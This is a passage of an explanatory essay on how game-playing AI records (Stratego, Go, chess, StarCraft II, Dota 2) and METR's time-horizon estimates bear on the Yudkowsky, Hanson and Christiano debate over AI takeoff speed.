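Stratego is the clearest recent case of another team far surpassing DeepMind's last published result. Two players secretly arrange 40 pieces each on a 10-by-10 board and try to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights, and there are over 10^33 possible arrangements, so programs can't easily search ahead as they do in Go.

In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), DeepMind claimed that its program DeepNash played at human-expert level. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), DeepNash ranked third among players on the online platform Gravon. DeepMind didn't claim to have passed the best humans, so it wasn't presenting a restricted win as mastery. But an observer in 2024 could have taken third place as a sign that hidden information had stopped the usual methods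 from progressing.

The next year, a university team built a much stronger program for a few thousand dollars. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that the program, Ataraxos, won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. If the two were equally strong and the games independent, the chance of Ataraxos winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games would be about 1 in 3,900.

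The conditions were better than in most of the matches from 2016 to 2019. Niemeijer had 20 games over three weeks to look for weaknesses, and the team told him that the program would not adapt to him. He earned $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against visitors. Ataraxos and DeepNash are compared indirectly, by their results against humans, but the difference between DeepNash's third place on one platform and Ataraxos's 85% score against Niemeijer is large.

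Spending can't explain this improvement. The computing for Ataraxos's main training run cost about 1/500 as much as DeepMind's, and the run used about 1/30 as many games of self-play. Sokota and colleagues attribute the gain to better training, a very fast simulator and a new way to search when information is hidden. They started with large updates to the network and strong penalties for straying from random play, then reduced both as training went on. Before each move, Ataraxos guessed the opponent's hidden pieces many times and played out its options against those guesses. DeepNash did not use search. Stratego's apparent plateau after 2022 therefore reflected the methods people had tried and the small number of teams working on the game, rather than a limit on what programs could do.

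### METR's "at least 16 hours"

A record can also give only a lower bound on progress while everyone is still measuring, if the test is too easy. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a human expert needs. Its tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

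The limit comes from how METR calculates the horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits a curve to each model's results, showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and estimating it needs enough tasks both shorter and longer than that. But only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. A few lucky or unlucky results on those five could change the estimate a great deal, so METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

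Reading "at least 16 hours" as a plateau would repeat the error made in Go. If two successive models had true horizons of 20 and 40 hours, METR could report only "at least 16 hours" for both, and a chart that plotted each at 16 would show no progress even though the horizon had doubled.

METR's problem is easier to fix than a lab's departure. METR labels the value as a lower bound, and it can add longer tasks and retest the model for as long as it has access. DeepMind's rating for AlphaGo Zero has no such label, and outsiders can't repeat the test. METR also warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models, so a model's absence is not evidence that it did worse than the models shown. Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 are among those METR lists as having no time horizon.

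## How do arguments about takeoff speed use these records?

People who expect a sudden takeoff and people who expect a gradual one have both used Go as evidence, and both have relied on AlphaGo Zero's strength. Go programs certainly improved much faster from 2012 to 2017 than they had before, probably gaining at least four or five more years' worth of progress than they would have at the earlier rate. The figure could be nearer ten, depending on how strong AlphaGo Zero was, but DeepMind never tested it against people. The two sides also disagree about how much can be inferred about AI in general from a jump in one game, which better ratings wouldn't settle.

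### Yudkowsky's argument from AlphaGo Zero

The dispute is older than AlphaGo. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), debated the economist Robin Hanson on a blog. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) recounts that Hanson expected many people to build on each other's inventions over decades, as in the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky expected a "foom", in which AI would become vastly superhuman in a few hours to a few years, largely because it could help to improve itself.

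When DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that it was evidence for his side. His argument's four main premises depend to different degrees on what DeepMind did not measure.

| Premise | Evidence in 2017 | What it needs that nobody measured |
|---|---|---|
| In two years, Go programs went from never beating a professional on equal terms to far above all of them | Wins over Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and Ke Jie, and 60 online wins | The size of the lead over people |
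| A simpler, better design produced the gain, without human Go knowledge | AlphaGo Zero's wins over two earlier versions | Almost nothing, since AlphaGo Zero only has to be the stronger program |
| One lab got far ahead of everyone else | No other known program came close | How long the lead would have lasted if DeepMind had kept its method secret |
| General AI could gain ability as fast or faster | Go programs gained this fast without improving themselves | How AI research differs from Go, which no game result can show |

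Yudkowsky summed up the first premise by saying that Go programs had become "so strongly superhuman they're not really bothering any more". He took DeepMind's exit as evidence of its program's strength. He was partly right about the motive, since Hassabis and Silver saw few higher goals left in matches against people. But labs also leave games when their programs are not far ahead, so leaving is weak evidence of a large lead. IBM retired Deep Blue after a narrow win, DeepMind left StarCraft II with a program that ranked below the champions, and OpenAI left Dota 2 with one that could play only 17 heroes.

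Yudkowsky had been more cautious during the match in Seoul. In a note to *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016), he wrote that people might not know for several years what truly superhuman play against a top professional looks like. DeepMind left Go a year later, which made that harder to find out.

The second premise has held up best. Yudkowsky emphasised that AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human Go knowledge. In the debate, Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge of each field to matter more than what he called architecture, the basic design of a system. At least in Go, architecture mattered more. KataGo and Facebook's ELF later learned from self-play too, so this conclusion no longer depends on DeepMind's unreleased program.

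The third premise has held up less well. Yudkowsky thought others might be unable to copy AlphaGo Zero because they lacked Google's TPU chips, DeepMind's expertise or both. Facebook trained ELF on ordinary graphics processors and released it seven months after the AlphaGo Zero paper. However, DeepMind had published its method, so this doesn't show how long a secretive lab could have stayed ahead.

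Yudkowsky acknowledged that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn from playing itself. He argued that if general AI had to develop slowly, with contributions from many companies, progress in Go shouldn't have looked the way it did. He also admitted that he hadn't predicted the speed of AlphaGo's progress and had lost money betting against it.

### Hanson's reply

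Hanson replied that fast progress in one narrow field is weak evidence about takeoff. He cared whether one AI system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the whole economy. Computer scientists have long had simple tools that are superhuman at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and Hanson counted AlphaGo Zero as another such tool.

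He expected general AI to need many such tools in complex combinations, as most large software does. The main difficulty in such a system is managing the complexity, so finding one more good tool doesn't give a team a decisive lead. He thought the best evidence would be how complex strong, broad systems turn out to be.

A reader objected that AlphaGo Zero had reduced complexity, because a single network had replaced most of the many hand-made parts in earlier Go programs. Similar networks had also worked for recognising images and playing Atari games. Hanson answered that he counted the result as going from N simple tools to N + 1.

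Hanson's argument doesn't depend on AlphaGo Zero's rating. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* argues that it doesn't depend on whether progress inside DeepMind was sudden either, because Hanson saw Go as a narrow technology and could accept sudden progress there. Evidence about how wide a range of tasks one system can handle matters more to his argument, and that evidence is mixed. Large language models handle many kinds of tasks with one fairly simple design, which fits Yudkowsky's expectations better than Hanson's. But specialised programs still beat them easily at chess, and companies often have to combine them with other software to make them useful.

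### Christiano's calculation

By 2021, Paul Christiano had become the main defender of the gradual view. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He reasoned that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly weaker one that already has large effects. According to Alexander, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

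AlphaGo is an obvious objection to this view. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that a system with 19 of the 20 key ideas needn't have 95% of the final system's ability. He said AlphaGo added very little to existing AI technology and yet "broke trends on Go performance". DeepMind's own experiments support him on this point. Two changes to the design of AlphaGo's network together added about 1,200 Elo points, with no new training games.

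Christiano responded by estimating how far AlphaGo had broken the trend, in a conversation published that year with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, who also works on AI forecasting. He first measured progress in stones. Go programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, and by 2012 they had reached 4 or 5 dan, a strong amateur rank. The version that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger, close to the trend. Later versions added about eight stones. After allowing for extra computing power and inflated ratings, he put Go about five years ahead of schedule.

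He then repeated the estimate in Elo points and got a larger answer. DeepMind's best program was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012, and the earlier trend was about 200 points a year:

3,200 / 200 = 16 years of progress

16 − 5 = 11 years ahead of schedule

At least two of the 11 years came from the more powerful hardware the program used during games, and self-play ratings exaggerate gaps at the top of the scale. Adjusting for both lowered his estimate to seven to nine years. In a later edit, he wrote that his best guess was about ten, which he agreed was much more than five.

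Christiano called the program AlphaZero, but the chart he cited is from the AlphaGo Zero paper. His figure fits the chart's ratings, which are 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero and about 1,900 for the older program Crazy Stone. Much of the gap therefore depends on the part of DeepMind's scale that no human result supports. The table shows what happens if the true gap was smaller.

| Elo gap to the 2012 programs | Years of progress at 200 points a year | Years ahead of schedule | After subtracting two years for hardware |
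|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 (Christiano's figure) | 16 | 11 | 9 |
| 2,400 (a quarter less) | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| 1,600 (half) | 8 | 3 | 1 |

The trend would only explain the whole improvement if the true gap was 1,000 points, or 69% less than Christiano's figure.

Cutting the gap by half is probably too much. If the whole error were at the top of the scale, AlphaGo Zero's true rating would be 3,585, barely above Lee Sedol's 3,518 and below the 3,739 of AlphaGo Lee, which it beat 100–0. Master's sixty straight online wins also imply a minimum rating. If its opponents averaged 3,400 on DeepMind's scale, a little below Lee, then Master's rating was about 3,900 or higher, at least 1,900 points above the programs of 2012. That is over nine years of progress in five, or more than four years ahead of schedule, before subtracting anything for hardware.

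A cut of a quarter is more plausible, and DeepMind's handicap games give it some support. The handicaps add up to a ten-stone gap between Master and the best earlier software. At 230 Elo points per stone, a conversion Christiano took from DeepMind, the rating gap between Crazy Stone and Master is about 13 stones, so the handicap games suggest a gap nearly a quarter smaller. This is only a rough check, because these were also games between programs.

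The old trend is uncertain too. Christiano remarked that nobody keeps records for Go as detailed as those for chess. According to AI Impacts, David Fotland, who wrote one of the best early Go programs, warned that the data are poor for the years before programs played on the KGS server. Programs rarely entered human tournaments then, so they had no proper ratings. If a stone is worth 230 points and programs gained one stone a year, the trend was 230 points a year instead of 200. That change alone cuts Christiano's 11 years to about nine.

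### Was Go just neglected?

Christiano thought the jump was possible because there had been "extremely little investment in playing better go" before DeepMind arrived. When few people work on a problem, easy improvements go undiscovered, and a well-funded team can find many of them at once. He expected AI research to attract enormous investment long before AI could do most of that research, which would leave far fewer easy improvements to find. If he is right, even an 11-year jump in Go is compatible with a gradual takeoff.

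Chess is a useful comparison because DeepMind used nearly the same method there. AlphaZero led Stockfish by about 100 Elo points, or roughly two years of progress at the rate on the Swedish list. Programmers had worked hard on chess for decades, and the jump was much smaller than in Go, which fits Christiano's explanation well. But most of the games were draws, which keeps rating gaps small, and Yudkowsky pointed out that DeepMind was aiming for a more general chess program, not the strongest possible one.

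The chess record isn't perfectly smooth either. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures jumps in years of past progress, as Christiano did, and finds one in 2007 equal to just over five years. Computer chess was already a mature field by then, so years of attention to a problem don't rule out large jumps. Faster hardware may explain some of the 2007 jump.

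Go programs also moved through the top human levels much faster than chess programs. According to IEEE Spectrum's *AlphaGo Wins Game One Against World Go Champion*, chess programs took nine years to go from first beating a grandmaster to world mastery, while AlphaGo took five months to go from Fan Hui to Lee Sedol. The magazine attributed much of the difference to AlphaGo's ability to improve itself through play, whereas chess programs had needed constant adjustment by engineers and chess masters. If that is correct, the speed came partly from the method, and more money for the old methods would have done much less to make progress gradual.

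Money alone doesn't explain later progress, either. Wu built KataGo with at most 28 graphics processors, and a university team surpassed DeepMind's Stratego program for a few thousand dollars. Both cases suggest that ideas were scarcer than computers. Christiano could reply that ideas are scarce where few people are looking for them, and that few were looking in either game. A ten-year jump in a field where many well-funded teams had been competing for years would be stronger evidence against his explanation.

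Christiano conceded that "if AI-improving-AI was like AlphaZero, then it would happen extremely fast". He and Yudkowsky therefore agree about what follows if automating AI research resembles Go, but Christiano expects it to look more like a large industry, in which many companies make steady improvements.

### Smooth by which measure?

Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen stones as the unit of Go strength in hindsight, to make progress look predictable. He asked what the chess graph would look like if strength were measured in pawn handicaps, and whether professional ranks were close together in Elo or only in stones. He thought going from 5-dan amateur to top professional in four years was a huge leap, and doubted that the earlier programs had been 5 dan under normal conditions. Christiano answered that by "stone" he meant a fixed number of Elo points, and that the graph he had shared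 dated from 2014, before AlphaGo.

A graph of Go progress in real handicap stones would show a much smaller jump above human level than a graph in Elo. AlphaGo Zero's rating was about 1,400 points above those of top professionals, which would be six stones at 230 Elo points a stone. But KataGo, which is probably stronger than AlphaGo Zero, gave Shin Jin-seo two stones in their 2026 match and lost 2–1. Either AlphaGo Zero's rating is inflated or a stone is worth far more than 230 points between players this strong.

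A reader of Alexander's article raised a different objection. Even if a graph of Elo ratings inside DeepMind's London office was smooth, everyone else saw a sudden jump. DeepMind's published ratings give some idea of how smooth it was:

| Step | Elo points gained | Time between the versions' matches |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier software to AlphaGo Fan | About 1,200 | Unknown |
| AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Lee | 595 | 5 months |
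| AlphaGo Lee to Master | 1,119 | About 9 months |

The last two steps both average roughly 1,400 points a year, seven times the old trend. The gains after AlphaGo Fan therefore look fast but steady, although the second of these steps relies on DeepMind's in-house ratings. The first step, to AlphaGo Fan, was the biggest surprise for outsiders, who saw no program in between. Answers to two questions on Issawiki would help show whether there was also a jump inside the lab: how good was DeepMind's second-best attempt, and how many designs did it throw away?

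Outsiders had some warning of AlphaGo. Irpan (2016) wrote that it hadn't surprised him, because DeepMind had released a paper on neural networks for Go in December 2014. Clark and Storkey had published similar work ten days earlier, and Facebook was also working on Go. However, the Fan Hui match stayed secret for over three months.

Whether outsiders can see progress matters because a slow takeoff is supposed to give people time to prepare. If AI gets better gradually inside a company that publishes nothing, governments and other researchers get no more warning than they would from a sudden jump. In Go, nobody outside DeepMind could have measured the progress made between October 2015 and January 2016.

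### How surprising was AlphaGo?

Both sides also argue about what people expected, because a trend is useful only if someone can predict from it. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that Go programs were improving by about one dan a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade, but a program did so within about two years.

Others had expected superhuman Go sooner. Miles Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, reported that Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in 2011 and predicted that programs would be superhuman in four years, only a year too early. In 2015, Michael Bowling, an expert on game programs, predicted it would take five years at most. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo might have been a few years ahead of reported performance, but that forecasters should have allowed for a large company adding data, hardware and effort.

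Yudkowsky later recalled that "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, had given AlphaGo only a 20% chance of beating Lee. Other participants in the discussion found that the forecast on Good Judgment Open had been 65% the day before the match, and the one on Metaculus 64%. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant superforecasters, not everyone on those sites. Much of the surprise had probably come in January, when DeepMind announced its win over Fan Hui.

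The writer gwern, whom Alexander quotes, objected to relying on trends at all. Programs that used tree search without neural networks had stopped improving much, and even in 2021 they were still far weaker than human champions. The long-term trend continued only because someone found a new method. Brundage had also noticed a slowdown in the years before AlphaGo.

This is a serious problem for counting years ahead of schedule. If the old methods would have gained only 100 Elo points a year after 2012, the same 3,200 points represent 32 years of progress. If they would have gained nothing, the number of years is undefined. Alexander still sided with Christiano, because progress can be gradual overall even when each method eventually stalls. But extending a trend also assumes that the next method will arrive on time.

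### Arguments in 2025 and 2026

The argument about Go started again in 2025, in the comments on *The Problem*, an essay by MIRI. One reader suggested that Go programs had gone instantly from too weak to train against to far better than any human training partner. Another disagreed, pointing out that the program Zen had reached 5 dan by 2011 and people were already practising against it. By 2014, it was useful even to players preparing to become professionals.

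The second reader also thought that Lee Sedol could probably have beaten the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, and noted that Lee took a game even from the later version. He accepted the common summary that Go programs went from losing to children to beating everyone in 18 years, but said it left out 2011 to 2015, when they were about as good as the strongest amateurs. Those years make progress through the human range look much less abrupt, but they don't affect the argument about what happened after programs passed it.

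In *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (May 2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Eric Jang described rebuilding AlphaGo. He said that work which once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars now takes a few thousand dollars of rented computing, partly because language models can write code. That is large progress, but it wouldn't appear on a graph of the highest Elo rating. Even after rebuilding the program, Jang said he wasn't certain whether KataGo was stronger than AlphaGo Zero.

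Patel's introduction, *Eric Jang*, connects the project to the debate about an intelligence explosion. Jang had language models work on improving his program. They were good at running experiments and tuning settings, but struggled to choose the next question and to escape dead ends. This is closer to a gradual takeoff, in which AI speeds up parts of research before it can do all of it, though we can't tell from one project how long that stage will last.

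The same introduction gives a technical reason why Go might be a poor guide to other kinds of AI. AlphaGo's search suggests a better move in every position, which gives the network a learning signal on every turn. When a language model solves a problem after writing 100,000 tokens (pieces of words), training has to identify which of them led to the right answer. With signals this sparse, self-training may produce slower progress than it did in Go.

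### If the ratings are wrong, or two games are unfinished

If AlphaGo Zero was weaker than its rating suggests, neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano would have to change his mind about takeoff. Yudkowsky would lose some support for the description "so strongly superhuman", but he could still say that Go programs passed every professional within two years of first beating one. Christiano would have a smaller exception to explain, perhaps five to seven years instead of ten.

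If DeepMind's method could have gone much further, the fast view would gain some support, because every extra 200 points would add a year to Christiano's figure if DeepMind had reached them quickly. The later record makes it fairly likely that the method had this room to improve. KataGo still gets much stronger when it has more time to search, although *Truth From Zero?* (2017), a blog post on AlphaZero, described AlphaZero's skill as "approaching perfection". The slowdown at the end of AlphaGo Zero's training is therefore poor evidence that sudden progress soon runs into a limit.

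A higher ceiling would still not answer Hanson's objection to the fast view, because even a perfect Go player can only play Go. Christiano's explanation would also hold, because Go could have had more room for improvement and still have been neglected. Whatever the ceiling, the old trend would not have reached AlphaGo Zero's rating until 2028.

StarCraft II and Dota 2 matter most to the view that 2016 to 2019 was a series of sudden victories in ever harder games. If both are counted as unfinished, Go is the only one of the three in which programs clearly went from losing to professionals to beating all of them under full rules, and one such case is much weaker evidence of a general pattern than three would be. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five still improved very quickly, but mostly within the human range or in a restricted version of the game.

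The two games don't support the gradual view either, because hardly anyone with the labs' resources has tried to finish the work on them since 2019. The time programs spend in the human range also depends on where that range starts. In one online discussion of takeoff, a participant argued that a fair comparison for Go should leave out people who have never trained, which reduces the range to about ten stones. At the old rate of a stone a year, programs would cross it in about ten years instead of more than thirty.
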